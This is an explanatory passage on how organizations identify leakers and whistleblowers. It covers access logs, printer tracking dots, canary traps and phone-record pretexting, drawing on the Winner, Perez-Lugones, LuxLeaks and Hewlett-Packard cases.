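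### Her sentence, and whether she was a whistleblower

Winner pleaded guilty in June 2018, confirming what the affidavit had alleged. In August a federal judge sentenced her to five years and three months in prison. Prosecutors called it the longest sentence a federal court had imposed for leaking government information to the media.

People still disagree about whether Winner was a whistleblower. Gosztola (2026), in *DOJ Accuses CIA Contractor Of Leaking To Anti-Imperialist Substack*, lists her among "truth-tellers" and calls her an NSA whistleblower. US law doesn't treat her as one, since she gave classified material to the press. Another objection is that the report she leaked revealed no misconduct by the NSA, whose analysts were doing their job by describing a foreign attack.

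A whistleblower can also report a danger, such as election interference. Winner later said she believed the public was being misled about what Russia had done. By that account, she fits the ordinary meaning of "whistleblower" reasonably well, even though the agency whose report she leaked had done nothing wrong. Her critics can still reply that she had tried no other way to raise her concern, and that one contractor is badly placed to judge what a top-secret report will reveal about how the agency gathers intelligence.

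### Perez-Lugones and the missing bullet point

The case against Aurelio Perez-Lugones rests on several matches rather than a single document. He was a systems engineer for a government contractor in Maryland. He held a top-secret clearance and had unusually wide access because he maintained classified computer systems. The FBI arrested him on 8 January 2026 and alleges that he passed classified information to Hannah Natanson of the Washington Post, who contributed to five articles that used it.

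In *Affidavit in Support of an Application Under Rule 41 for Warrants*, Johnson (2026) compared the dates of the articles with the contractor's activity on the classified system.

| Alleged activity | Article published | Days between |
|---|---|---|
| 28 October 2025: printed a report | 31 October | 3 |
| 5 November: printed a summary of intelligence reporting | 11 November | 6 |
| 4 December: printed a report | 8 December | 4 |
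| 5 January 2026: viewed a report | 6 January | 1 |
| 8 January: viewed a report | 9 January | 1 |

Five matches are much harder to explain as chance than one, which would mean little because other people may have opened the same report that week. But Johnson doesn't say in the affidavit how many other people opened or printed these reports, so it's unclear whether Perez-Lugones was the only person who fitted all five articles or one of several.

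The evidence linking Perez-Lugones to the October article is more specific. According to the criminal complaint, he took screenshots of the report, pasted them into a Word file with the default name "Document1" and printed it. The FBI believes that people do this to keep a classified title out of the print log. If that was his aim, he succeeded only in part, because his employer could retrieve copies of the printed pages as well as the file names.

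The copies showed that he had cropped one screenshot badly, making one of the four bullet points at the end of the report illegible. The Washington Post article quoted only the other three.

The strength of the match as evidence can be estimated. Suppose a different source had given the newspaper a complete copy, and its journalists had quoted three of the four points. If each point was equally likely to be dropped, they would have left out that particular one a quarter of the time. On this assumption, the match provides 2 bits of evidence, enough to cut a list of 20 suspects to about 5. The evidence is somewhat stronger if the journalists would probably have quoted all four points from a complete copy. In either case, the match is useful support for the other records but too weak to identify anyone without them.

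The records seem to have led to closer surveillance. On 12 December, four days after the third article, the FBI began following Perez-Lugones from 6 a.m. to 10 p.m. every day, and it soon had a camera on his home around the clock. Agents never saw him meet Natanson. People watching him at work saw him look back and forth between a classified screen and a yellow notepad as he wrote, and he later left the building with a page from the notepad. Handwritten notes don't appear in print logs, so investigators needed this surveillance to connect the January articles to anything he might have carried out.

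On 8 January agents stopped him outside his home, and he unlocked his phone. They reported finding messages to Natanson on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, along with two files marked as classified. He had set the messages to delete after a day. The agents also found a classified report in a lunch box in his car. If a court accepts this evidence, it will be far stronger than the matching dates, because it shows information passing between the two people.

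### What the courts have decided so far

A grand jury indicted Perez-Lugones on 22 January on five counts of transmitting national defense information and one of retaining it. Each count carries up to 10 years in prison, according to the Justice Department's *Maryland Man Indicted on Unlawful Transmission and Retention of Classified National Defense*. CP24's *Possible leaker to Washington Post told officers he 'mishandled classified information'* (2026), citing a hearing transcript, reported that prosecutors told a court he had admitted mishandling classified information and was angry about recent government activity.

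He has pleaded not guilty. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Second judge maintains DOJ can't search data seized from Post reporter* (2026) reported in early May that a judge had released him until his trial, having found little risk that he would leak more. AlterNet's *Navy veteran accused of leaking classified info released by judge* reported that his lawyer had argued he no longer had a job, a clearance or access to classified systems, and that the judge ordered him to stay off the internet. By then, no court had ruled on whether he was the source. The judges who approved the complaint and the warrants had found only probable cause, a much lower standard than proof at trial, and the defense had not yet been able to challenge the FBI's matches before a jury.

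On 14 January the FBI searched Natanson's home and took her phone, two laptops and other devices. She had received information from more than 1,200 confidential sources in the previous year, and the government itself expected only a small fraction of the seized material to concern Perez-Lugones. In May, Judge Anthony Trenga of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia upheld an earlier ruling that the court, not the Justice Department, should search the devices for relevant material (*Memorandum Opinion and Order*, 2026). A search by the department might have exposed hundreds of sources who had nothing to do with Perez-Lugones.

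### Starting from the readers

Investigators can also start with an outlet's readers. In October 2026 the FBI arrested Ian Brinksman, a contractor who provided services to the CIA, and charged him with leaking to Aída Chávez, a journalist he was dating, who publishes the newsletter Capital & Empire. According to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *CIA contractor charged with leaking classified reports to journalist* (2026), the FBI alleges that no more than six people visited the newsletter from the government facility between March and October, and that only Brinksman had viewed five particular articles and opened the five classified reports that matched them.

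His visits to the newsletter are weak evidence on their own, because he had an obvious reason to read what his girlfriend wrote. The allegation that he opened five reports outside the scope of his work is stronger. The FBI also claims that the timing of his calls to Chávez fits with when he opened the reports. Gosztola describes an alleged routine in which Brinksman opened a report, left the secure area to get his phone from his car, called Chávez and went back to work. The building's entry records would show his absences, and the phone company's records would show the calls.

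These are also allegations. Brinksman's public defender declined to comment (Trotta, 2026, *US accuses government contractor of leaking classified info to girlfriend's Substack*). The civil liberties group Defending Rights and Dissent said he is entitled to a presumption of innocence and called the charge an abuse of the Espionage Act.

### LuxLeaks: two sources at one firm

Private firms can run the same kind of search without a prosecutor. PwC's Luxembourg office obtained tax rulings for multinational companies, in which the tax authority confirmed in advance how it would treat their arrangements. The French television program *Cash Investigation* reported on some of the rulings in May 2012. In November 2014 the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published hundreds of them and some tax returns, in what became known as LuxLeaks. Two PwC employees, acting separately, had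 leaked the documents.

PwC identified Antoine Deltour first. After the 2012 broadcast, an internal investigation found that Deltour, an auditor, had copied about 45,000 pages, including 538 files on tax rulings, just before he left the firm in October 2010. He said he had been looking for training materials and came across the rulings by chance. He had left about a year and a half before the broadcast, so a search limited to current staff or recent activity would have missed him. The amount he copied would also have made him stand out.

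Raphaël Halet copied far less. He worked in administration at PwC, leading a small team that handled clients' tax returns. After seeing the program, he contacted its reporter, Édouard Perrin, and in late 2012 gave him 14 tax returns and two cover letters. A second internal investigation identified Halet about two years later. The European Court of Human Rights recounts this in *Halet v. Luxembourg* (2023) but says little about which records PwC used to identify him. Access logs alone would probably have left several candidates, because his team opened tax returns every day. PwC also obtained a French court order to search his home for evidence of his contact with Perrin, and dismissed him.

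A Luxembourg court convicted both men in 2016. Deltour's case went to the country's highest court, which recognized him as a whistleblower, and in 2018 an appeal court acquitted him over the tax rulings. The appeal court had earlier fined Halet €1,000, finding that his documents added little to a debate already under way and that the harm to PwC therefore outweighed the public interest in them.

Halet took his case to the European Court of Human Rights, lost there in 2021, and won before its Grand Chamber on 14 February 2023 by 12 votes to 5. The court applied a test it had developed in 2008, based on whether the person had another effective way to report, whether the information was authentic, whether they acted in good faith, how much public interest the information had, how much harm the disclosure did, and how severe the penalty was. The dispute was mainly about whether the public interest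 outweighed the harm.

The Grand Chamber found that the Luxembourg judges had defined the public interest too narrowly. It said information can deserve protection even if it isn't wholly new, because a debate about tax avoidance doesn't end with the first revelation. The court accepted that PwC had suffered some damage but concluded that the public interest outweighed it, and that even a modest criminal fine could deter others. It ruled that Luxembourg had violated Halet's freedom of expression and awarded him €15,000 in damages, plus costs.

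The court's ruling gave Halet protection eight years after he lost his job, but it addressed his conviction and not PwC's search for him. An employer in Europe can therefore still check its logs after a leak, though it now runs a greater risk that the person it finds has a right to protection.

### Where the records mislead

Access logs are least useful when everyone opens the same file. If 3,000 employees have read a memo on the company intranet, the log barely narrows the list of suspects. Comparing logs across a series of leaks may narrow it further, since fewer people will have opened every document, but the calculation is easy to get wrong.

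Having opened every leaked report is weaker evidence of guilt when the reports cover the same country, because they attract the same readers. Suppose 1,000 people can open an agency's reports and each report attracts 100 readers. If those readers were random, the chance that a particular person had opened all five leaked reports would be 1 in 100,000, so anyone who had would look guilty. But if all five cover one country, and 20 analysts open everything about it, all 20 will match, and at least 19 of them will be innocent if there was only one leaker. In both of the 2026 cases, the FBI tries to meet this objection by alleging that the reports lay outside the suspect's duties. That helps, although some people read outside their duties out of curiosity.

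A log also records which account was used, which may not identify the person using it. Hospital staff may share a login on a busy ward, and office workers leave their screens unlocked. The NSA told Congress in 2014 that a civilian employee had typed his password on Snowden's computer and that Snowden had captured it without the employee's knowledge. Snowden denied stealing passwords. If the NSA was right, a log of what Snowden opened with that password would have shown his colleague's name.

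Sometimes nobody has kept the record. Officials acknowledged in 2013 that the NSA's site in Hawaii, where Snowden worked, lacked the agency's latest monitoring software, and that they might never learn everything he had taken. They didn't need logs to identify him because he had named himself. If a company deletes its access logs after 90 days, a leaker who waits four months before contacting a journalist may leave nothing to find. PwC could examine Deltour's copying afterward only because the evidence had survived.

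Searching for contact with an outlet introduces a further bias. The NSA checked the six people's desk computers and found Winner's emails about a podcast. It would have found nothing from a more careful source who used a private phone. This kind of search therefore flags careless leakers and people who happen to like the outlet, but tends to clear leakers who planned ahead.

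## Marks in the document: printer dots and altered copies

Access logs are of little use if thousands of people opened a file or if the employer has deleted the records, but the leaked copy may still carry a mark that shows where it came from. Many color laser printers automatically add tracking dots to every page. An organization can also set a canary trap by giving each recipient a slightly different version of a text, so that a leaked copy shows who received it.

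### How a printer marks a page

In 1971 activists broke into a small FBI office in Media, Pennsylvania, and sent copies of its files to the press. Anzuoni's *Tracing Paper* recounts how Xerox helped the FBI establish that the activists had used a Xerox 660 copier. The company also supplied a list of customers who leased that model, but then refused to help further. More than 200 agents worked on the case, but the FBI never prosecuted anyone for the raid.

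The FBI knew the model of the machine but not which individual machine it was. Tracking dots identify the individual machine by putting its serial number on every page. Fuji-Xerox developed them in the mid-1980s, when governments were worried about counterfeit money, and other manufacturers followed without telling their customers. The public learned about the dots in 2004, when the Dutch journalist Wilbert de Vries reported that railway police were using them to trace a gang that forged train tickets.

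The best-understood tracking-dot pattern comes from Xerox's older DocuColor printers. EFF's *DocuColor Tracking Dot Decoding Guide* describes a grid of 15 columns by 8 rows that the printer repeats over the whole page, so even a scrap of paper may hold a complete copy. The yellow dots are very hard to see on white paper in ordinary light, but they look black under blue light.

Each column holds a number in binary. The top row is used only to check for errors. The other seven rows are worth 64, 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1, and the number is the sum of the values of the rows that contain a dot. For instance, dots in the rows worth 16 and 4 make 20.

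The decoding program that EFF (2005) published reads the minute from column 2, the hour from column 5, the day from column 6, the month from column 7 and the year from column 8. It reads the serial number two digits at a time from columns 14, 13, 12 and 11. Some serial numbers have only six digits and don't use column 14, so the program gives both a six-digit and an eight-digit answer.

The dots in the leftmost column and the top row help detect misreadings. The printer adds them to make the number of dots odd in every column and in every row except the top one. If someone overlooks a single dot, one row and one column have an even number, and the program can restore the missing dot where they cross. It can't repair two mistakes. If both are in the same column, for example, that column's count stays odd, so the program finds two faulty rows but no faulty column.

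### Reading the dots on Winner's page

Outside experts decoded the printer dots on Reality Winner's leaked report soon after The Intercept published it. Robert Graham, on the blog Errata Security (2017), zoomed in on a white part of the published file and took a screenshot. He inverted the colors, turned the image upside down and entered the dots in EFF's decoder. The decoder gave a printing time of 6:20 on 9 May 2017 and a printer serial number of 535218 or 29535218. The Washington Post repeated the process and got the same result, according to The Salt Lake Tribune (2017).

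The table works backward from that answer to the dots that produce it under EFF's rules.

| Column | Meaning | Rows with a dot | Value | Check dot in top row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Minute | 16, 4 | 20 | Yes |
| 5 | Hour | 4, 2 | 6 | Yes |
| 6 | Day | 8, 1 | 9 | Yes |
| 7 | Month | 4, 1 | 5 | Yes |
| 8 | Year | 16, 1 | 17 | Yes |
| 14 | Serial number, digits 1–2 | 16, 8, 4, 1 | 29 | Yes |
| 13 | Serial number, digits 3–4 | 32, 16, 4, 1 | 53 | Yes |
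| 12 | Serial number, digits 5–6 | 32, 16, 4 | 52 | No |
| 11 | Serial number, digits 7–8 | 16, 2 | 18 | Yes |

If Graham had missed the dot worth 4 in column 2, he would have read the time as 6:16. But column 2 and the row worth 4 would then both have contained an even number of dots, so the decoder would have corrected the error.

One early tweet gave a longer serial number, 5429535218. The extra 54 is probably the value of column 15, which EFF's program prints without interpreting. The Salt Lake Tribune reported the 54 as the printer's model number.

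The date in the dots matches the one in the FBI's affidavit. Graham pointed out that the NSA logs its print jobs, so it could use the dots to identify who had printed the page. A match would have been better evidence than Winner's emails about a podcast, because the dots were on the leaked pages themselves. It would also have distinguished her from the other five people who printed the report, unless one of them had used the same printer in the same minute.

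The dots could therefore have identified her printer, but no public record shows that investigators relied on them. The FBI's affidavit does not mention them, and neither do the Justice Department's statements about the arrest, according to Anzuoni. Investigators may have read the dots and kept quiet about it. The Los Angeles Times (2017) described the department as "cagey" about how it had found Winner so quickly. But investigators had little need of the dots, because they had a list of six names and then a confession.

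Even some people who study tracking dots have said that the dots identified her. TU Dresden's *Geheime Daten auf dem Druckpapier* (2018), which announced the university's own research on the dots, stated this as fact.

### The Dresden study and what came after

Richter, Escher and colleagues set out to read printer dots automatically in *Forensic Analysis and Anonymisation of Printed Documents* (2018). They examined 1,286 prints from 141 printers made by 18 manufacturers. According to TU Dresden's *Yellow dots identify printers* (2018), some of the prints came from a German research center that had studied the dots in 2005, when researchers still had to compare the images by hand.

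German researchers found four kinds of dot pattern, which hold 48, 64, 69 and 98 bits. The Register's *German researchers defeat printers' doc-tracking dots* (2018) described all four as new discoveries, but the paper's abstract mentions only one new pattern. The abstract is more plausible, because the largest pattern is probably the DocuColor grid that EFF had decoded 13 years earlier. That grid has 14 columns of seven dots, not counting its checks, which also makes 98 bits.

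The share of printers that leave dots is less clear. The university said that almost all color laser prints have them, but gave no percentage. EFF's list, which it no longer updates, covers nearly 200 printer models. About two-thirds left visible yellow dots, about a quarter did not, and the rest were unclear. EFF and its volunteers tested what they could get, so the sample isn't representative. The Register reported that the Dresden researchers saw no codes from Brother, Samsung or Tektronix machines, but EFF lists dots on both Brother models it covers.

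A page without yellow dots may still be traceable. EFF warned in 2017 that all recent commercial color laser printers probably add some kind of tracking code, though not necessarily in yellow dots. It based this warning partly on government documents suggesting that the major manufacturers had secretly agreed to make their output traceable, but says it doesn't know whether that is correct. ScienceBlogs' *News about the yellow dots on laser printouts* reports that a copy-shop owner examined numerous documents and often found no dots.

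Anzuoni, who runs a small press, writes that Xerox abandoned its original dot grid, which made EFF's decoder obsolete for newer machines. Anzuoni also tried the Dresden software on prints from two Xerox printers. It found nothing on either, although ultraviolet light showed dots on one of the pages.

Outsiders can read some printers' dot codes, and manufacturers may be able to read the ones outsiders can't. *The Interpretation of Yellow Dots Grids Made by Ricoh Xerographic Printers* (Naiba, 2023) shows how to get a machine's serial number from a Ricoh printout. In 2025, Pokémon card collectors decoded the dots on supposed prototypes from 1996 and found that many were printed in 2024.

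A printer's serial number is most useful to an employer that owns the printer. A large organization normally keeps an inventory of its equipment and can find the machine in minutes. If 50 people share it, the employer also needs the print log or the time encoded on the page to narrow them down. If the whistleblower used a printer at home, the employer would need help from the manufacturer or the shop that sold it, which would probably refuse without a court order.

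Printer dots can also appear on an anonymous letter that the whistleblower wrote and printed in color at work. A canary trap can't identify the writer of such a letter, because the organization never had the text to alter.

The dots are fairly easy to remove from a scan. The Dresden software can erase them from the white parts of a page, or add extra dots before printing to make the code meaningless. Converting the page to pure black and white is simpler. Sophos News' *Tool scrubs hidden tracking data from printed documents* reports that in 2017 security researcher Gabor Szathmari added this step to a document-cleaning tool made by First Look Media, The Intercept's owner.

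### How a canary trap works

The novelist Tom Clancy coined the term "canary trap" in *Patriot Games* (1987), but intelligence agencies had long used the method. The British security service MI5 called it a barium meal test, after the drink that makes the gut visible on an X-ray.

In the simplest version, the sender picks several places in a text where two wordings work equally well, such as "will not" or "won't", and "begin" or "start". With *k* places, there are 2<sup>*k*</sup> possible versions, so twelve places give 4,096, enough to send each person at a company of 4,000 a different one. If the whole text leaks with its wording intact, the company can look up whose copy it was.

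Newspapers more often print a sentence or two. Each marked place in the quotation halves the number of possible copies, so a quotation containing four of the 12 marked places cuts 4,000 suspects to about 250. Eight places would leave about 16. An investigator can narrow the 250 names further by checking them against an access log or a second quotation from the same text.

The trap works better on short quotations if each passage has more versions. In Clancy's novel, a CIA analyst writes six versions of each summary paragraph and makes the paragraphs lurid so that reporters will want to quote them. Four paragraphs give 6<sup>4</sup>, or 1,296, combinations, far more than the 96 numbered copies in the story. Quoting one paragraph would narrow the possible leakers from 96 recipients to about 16, and quoting two would narrow them to about three.

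An editor's small changes can make a leaked copy point to the wrong employee. When the wording varies in 12 places and 4,000 staff each get a different version, nearly every possible version belongs to someone. If a newspaper changes "won't" to "will not" at one of those places to fit its house style, it has almost certainly turned one employee's version into another's, and the mistake can't be detected from the text.

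The sender can guard against this the same way a printer does. The sender can add a 13th place as a check, choosing its wording so that every version has an odd number of second choices, such as contractions. One altered place then produces a version that nobody received, so the searcher knows that something is wrong. To work out which place the editor changed, as EFF's decoder can with a single dot, the sender needs 17 places in all. That is a lot of harmless variation to fit into a short email, but a sender who leaves out these checks may accuse the wrong person.

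### Tesla's altered emails

Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, gave the best-known account of a corporate canary trap, but it may not be accurate. In 2008 the Silicon Valley blog Valleywag published a letter in which a "Tesla insider" disclosed that the company had only about $9 million in cash. Four days later an employee apologized for writing it.

In 2022 someone asked Musk on Twitter how Tesla had caught the leaker. He replied that the company had sent everyone emails that looked identical but were "coded with either one or two spaces between sentences". NDTV reported that when asked what happened next, he answered, "They were invited to further their career elsewhere".

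The Intercept (2022) found the scheme feasible because nine sentences would give 512 versions and Tesla reportedly had fewer than 400 employees. But nine sentences have only eight gaps between them, enough for 256 versions, so Tesla would have needed ten sentences, which is still a short email.

But The Intercept found other accounts. Ashlee Vance's 2015 biography of Musk says Musk retyped the letter, printed it, and looked through the printer logs for a job of the same size. The Sunday Times and Gawker reported that investigators took fingerprints from a printout near a copier.

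Musk's version has another problem, because a spacing code marks text that the company sends out, and the insider wrote the Valleywag letter. The trap could have caught the insider only if he or she also leaked a coded email. If the trap led to the apology, it must have done so within four days. Vance's version fits the known facts better, although Musk may be remembering a different leak.

A second Tesla trap failed before it could catch anyone. According to a 2009 Gawker report, Musk sent each employee a slightly different version of an email he expected someone to leak to the media. Some copies had "I am" where others had "I'm". The email asked staff to sign a new nondisclosure agreement, and Tesla's general counsel apparently forwarded his own copy to the whole company. Employees could then compare the two versions and see the differences, and anyone who still wanted to leak the email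 could safely use the lawyer's copy.

Presumably nobody had told the general counsel about the trap. The sender has good reason to keep a trap secret even from senior colleagues, since one of them may be the source. But a colleague who doesn't know about it can ruin it by forwarding an email.

Comparing copies defeats most traps of this kind. If the sender assigns the wordings at random, two copies differ in about half of the marked places, and five copies together expose about 94% of them. Getting the other copies is difficult for a would-be leaker, since asking four colleagues for the same email may make one of them suspicious.

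The Intercept warns that a message sent to a group address may not be the same for everyone. A hypothetical system could remove everyone but one person from the mailing group, send that person a unique version, and repeat this for each member. Each recipient would see what looked like an ordinary message to all staff.

### Which marks survive copying

An organization can also hide a mark in the characters of a text. A zero-width space takes up no room on the screen, so an email can contain dozens of them without looking any different, and they usually remain when the text is copied and pasted. Lookalike characters can also serve as marks, such as a Cyrillic "а", which looks like a Latin "a" but has a different code.

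The lyrics website Genius used a related method when it suspected Google of copying its pages. It mixed straight and curly apostrophes so that they spelled "red-handed" in Morse code. The same pattern then appeared in Google's search results.

Double spaces are less reliable because web browsers normally display two spaces as one. People reading a leaked Tesla email on a blog would not have seen Musk's code, although it might have survived in the page's underlying text.

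A screen watermark puts the viewer's name, or a pattern that stands for it, over a document. Employers use it to identify people who photograph the screen with their own phones, which leaves no entry in a print log. People can easily see a name and crop it out unless it repeats across the page. A faint pattern is harder to notice, but blur or heavy image compression is more likely to destroy it.

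The type of mark largely determines what it can survive.

| Mark | Copying and pasting | Photographing | Retyping | Paraphrasing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking dots | No | Only in a sharp color image | No | No |
| Zero-width characters | Usually | No | No | No |
| Spacing | Sometimes | Usually, if legible | No, unless the typist copies it | No |
| Screen watermark | No | Yes if visible, perhaps if faint | No | No |
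| Altered wording | Yes | Yes | Yes | Mostly not |
| Altered fact | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the fact appears |

Retyping a document removes every identifying mark except changes to its words and facts. The Intercept therefore advises journalists who can't compare several copies not to reproduce the document and, ideally, not to quote from it either. This protects the source but gives readers less reason to believe the story, because they can't see the document.

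A journalist who carefully paraphrases a leaked document can still help identify the source by repeating a fact that was altered in the source's copy. In 2023, Apple reportedly fired an employee after sending staff different combinations of release dates for its software.

Journalists usually check a doubtful fact by asking a second source. But if the company gave that fact to only one person, asking may expose that person, because the second source may mention it to someone at work. If the journalist skips the check and the company invented the fact, the company can identify the source and also discredit the story. A whistleblower with a genuine complaint may then look like a liar.

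Planting false facts can also harm the organization. Staff may plan their work around the wrong date, and lying to everyone to catch one person gives the rest a reason to distrust the company's next announcement. Small changes in wording avoid this problem, so they are probably better for a document that people need to use.

### Whose copy leaked, and who leaked it

Canary traps and tracking dots can trace a leaked document to a particular copy or machine, but not to the person who leaked it. A 2026 Canadian case shows this limit. Although the leak was of personal data and revealed no wrongdoing, the marks worked as they would on a whistleblower's document.

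The Centurion Project, a group that supports Alberta independence, put a searchable database of voters online. Elections Alberta, which runs the province's elections, gives its voter list to political parties and some other recipients. It adds security features to each copy that show who received it, according to its *Unauthorized Use of List of Electors* (2026). These features identified the database as the Republican Party of Alberta's copy. Elections Alberta's *Message to Albertans from the Chief Electoral Officer* (2026) refers to "seeded names" in the party's copy, meaning entries planted among the 2.9 million voters.

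Planted names suit a long list, because nobody is going to retype millions of names, and a thief must find the planted ones before removing them. Elections Alberta received credible information about the leak on 27 April and had a court order against further use of the list by 30 April. It also began checking petitions for the planted names, since finding one on a signature sheet would suggest that somebody had used the leaked list to fill it in.

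The party had received its copy of the list legally, and the marks could not show how the list reached the Centurion Project. The party said it had given outside vendors access, as the law allowed, Western Standard reported. According to Global News, the project's leader, David Parker, said a third party had supplied the data but would not name it. The court therefore ordered both organizations to name everyone with whom they had shared the list or access to it. Elections Alberta believes that 23 people received full copies and another 545 used the database. In November the provincial government proposed tighter limits on access to the list and new penalties for misuse, according to Calgary Journal's *Alberta proposes new restrictions, penalties for provincial voter list after leak* (2026).

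Suppose an employer emails a differently altered copy of a document to each of 4,000 people, and the leaked copy matches the one sent to a manager. If an assistant and four other colleagues can read that manager's email, the mark narrows the suspects to six people. The employer has no more reason to pick the manager than the NSA had to pick Winner from the six people who printed her report, so it needs other evidence. There may also be more than six suspects, because the manager may have left a printed copy in a meeting room.

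Tesla's general counsel could easily have been wrongly blamed for a leak. Once he had forwarded his copy, anyone at the company could leak it, and an investigator who checked only the wording would have concluded that he was the source.

An employee can also create false evidence deliberately by leaking a colleague's copy of a marked email. The Dresden software can print an invented tracking code or copy the dots from another printer, so a page can carry the serial number of a machine that never printed it. Such forgery is probably rare, since a leaker who knows about the marks can usually just remove them. But because it is possible, for a match to be convincing, investigators also need to explain convincingly how the copy got from its recipient to the press.

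Employers sometimes act before they know who leaked a marked copy. In December 2020 the British MP Andrew Lewer lost his job as an aide to government ministers after a website published a letter warning aides not to leak. The letter was itself a canary trap, which could show whose copy the website had but not who had sent it.

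## Searches of phone records, email and computers

Some organizations search people's phone records, email and computers to find out how a leaked copy got from its recipient to a reporter, which a mark on the copy doesn't show. A phone bill may list a call to a newspaper, and a work computer may hold a draft of an anonymous letter.

Searches of phone records, email and computers nearly always collect more than is needed to identify the whistleblower. A print log for one report lists only the people who printed it, but someone looking for one call on a phone bill has to read the whole bill, including calls to doctors and relatives. The computer company Hewlett-Packard (HP) obtained the phone records of directors and reporters. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recorded what its scientists had on their screens. In Hyogo, a prefecture in western Japan, officials looking for the author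 of an anonymous document examined an official computer, and private information from it later spread.

### Hewlett-Packard's boardroom leak

One of HP's directors had talked to reporters about the company's plans. He revealed no wrongdoing or danger, so he was a leaker rather than a whistleblower, but an employer could use the same methods against either.

HP searched twice for the source of leaks. The first search ended in July 2005 without identifying anyone, according to Computerworld. On 23 January 2006, the news site CNET published an article by Dawn Kawamoto and Tom Krazit about HP's annual management retreat. An anonymous source had told them about the company's acquisition strategy, its planned product changes and the daily routine of the retreat. Patricia Dunn, who chaired HP's board, suspected a director because of the source's inside knowledge and ordered the second search, a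 private investigation, according to RCFP, a press-freedom group.

Dunn, chief executive Mark Hurd, general counsel Ann Baskins and the head of global security all approved the second search. An outside firm called SOS did much of the work. The House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Hewlett-Packard's Pretexting Scandal* (2006), the record of a congressional hearing, adds that HP's chief ethics lawyer, Kevin Hunsaker, ran the search from day to day. The people whose job was to object were therefore in charge of HP's search, whereas at Barclays the lawyers and compliance staff had told Jes Staley not to look for the author, and he had to bypass them.

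### How pretexting worked

Pretexting means using deceit or impersonation to get someone's private records without their consent. HP could read email on its own system, but phone companies held the private call records of its directors and of reporters. Pretexters impersonate customers because phone companies let customers see their own bills.

On 30 January, a week after the CNET article, someone used the last four digits of Kawamoto's husband's Social Security number to open an online AT&T account and obtained the phone records. Talking Biz News' *Hewlett-Packard obtained phone records of nine journalists* (2006) relays this account from the San Francisco Chronicle.

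Phone records show who called whom, when and for how long, but not what they said. Suppose a reporter's bill lists calls with three of a company's ten directors in the week before a story. That narrows the suspects to three, but two or all three of them may have been discussing something else. A director who met the reporter in person instead would not appear on the bill.

A reporter's phone bill also lists calls to sources for stories unrelated to the company. HP's investigators obtained information about hundreds of calls. BetaNews' *HP CEO* (2006) reports that Michael Holston, a lawyer who examined the affair for HP, gave the call figures at a press conference.

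| Whose phone records investigators obtained | Number |
|---|---|
| Current HP employees | 2 |
| Current or former directors, or their relatives | 7 |
| Journalists, or their relatives | 9 |

Half of these 18 people were journalists or their relatives, so they could not have been the source. *HP Admits Own Spokesman Targeted In Leak Probe* (Daly, 2006) reports that one of the two employees was HP's own spokesman. A spokesman's phone records are especially poor evidence of leaking, because the job involves talking to reporters. Holston said HP was having trouble getting all the documents from its outside investigator, so the total may have been higher than 18.

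### Surveillance and the tracer email

Besides searching phone records, investigators read HP's internal email and instant messages. They also followed reporters and directors, including one director on a trip to Colorado, as Hurd acknowledged in Burt (2006), *Dunn Resigns; HP CEO Hurd Apologizes for Investigation*. Representative Diana DeGette said at the hearing that investigators had tracked directors' wives to bingo parlors and reporters to their children's schools. HP's team considered placing spies disguised as janitors in newsrooms, according to Talking Biz News' *H-P chair resigns, CEO apologizes to journalists* (2006).

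HP's investigators also sent a reporter a bogus email with tracing software. Such a tracer signals its sender when somebody opens the message or its attachment, and may reveal the computer's internet address. If the reporter forwards the email to a source to check the tip in it, the source's computer may send a signal too. An editor's computer may do the same if the reporter forwards the email there, and the sender can't easily tell which of them opened it. The tracer also can't reach the source if the reporter describes the tip over the phone.

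The subcommittee's chairman, Ed Whitfield, said HP's records showed that Hurd had received information about the results of this sting, and he wanted to know whether Hurd had also known about the tracer. Hurd testified that he had agreed with the investigators at the time but would not do it again, InternetNews' *HP Takes a Capitol Beating* reported.

### Whether HP's lawyers should have known

SOS's lawyer said the firm's techniques were legal. Larry Sonsini, HP's outside counsel, wrote in June 2006 that pretexting was apparently a common method and that HP's use of it had been "well done and within legal limits".

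Whitfield accepted that HP could look for the source of a leak, but said that nobody can legitimately get another person's phone records without consent or a subpoena. He said he would have been alarmed if his staff had brought him the last 300 calls of a competitor's chief executive, and he saw no reason why a director's calls should be treated differently.

HP's lawyers had some excuse, because Congress had not yet explicitly banned the pretexting of phone records. Whitfield's committee had approved a bill to ban it, but the bill stalled before a vote planned for May. Pretexting could still be fraudulent without a law that named it, because someone had to impersonate a customer to get the records. Dunn told Congress she had thought phone records were publicly available, according to Out-Law News, although the company had needed investigators to get them.

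### What happened to the people who ran the search

Based on the second search, Dunn told the board on 18 May 2006 that the source was George Keyworth, a fellow director. The company did not renominate him.

By 25 September, HP had lost its chairwoman and two other directors over the affair, according to the Associated Press' *House Panel Subpoenas 3 in HP Scandal* (2006). Hunsaker and a security employee, Anthony Gentilucci, left that week. Baskins resigned on 28 September, the morning of the hearing, then joined nine other former employees and contractors in refusing to testify, citing their constitutional right not to incriminate themselves.

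In October, California charged Dunn and four others with four felonies, according to RCFP's *State files charges in HP private investigation case* (2006). The following March, a judge dismissed all the charges against Dunn. Parloff's *HP charges dismissed* (2007) reported that the judge would also dismiss those against three of her co-defendants. Parloff thought the state should never have brought the case and called it "ghoulish".

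HP itself settled with California in December 2006 for $14.5 million. CRN's *HP Settles California 'Pretexting' Charges, Pays $14.5 Million* divides this into $13.5 million for a new state fund, $650,000 in civil penalties and $350,000 for the attorney general's costs. Penalties were therefore less than 5% of the total. The fund was to pay for prosecuting future privacy crimes, according to RCFP's *HP to pay $14.5 million settlement in 'pretexting' scandal* (2006). HP also agreed to tighter oversight of its internal investigations. Ferguson's *HP Settles Civil Complaint for $14.5M* (2006) reports that HP admitted no liability and that the state agreed not to bring civil charges against HP's employees or directors.

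### The FDA scientists

Starting in 2007, scientists who reviewed medical devices for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) complained that managers were approving unsafe ones, including devices for detecting breast and colon cancer. They took their concerns to Congress, President-elect Obama's transition team and the Office of Special Counsel, a federal agency that protects government whistleblowers.

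The FDA knew who many of its critics were, but it wanted to know who was giving the press documents about devices still under review. On 28 March 2010 the New York Times reported that agency managers wanted to approve CT scans for colon cancer screening over their scientists' objections. The article drew on scores of internal documents about an application from General Electric. The company's lawyers complained to the FDA on 16 April and asked for an investigation.

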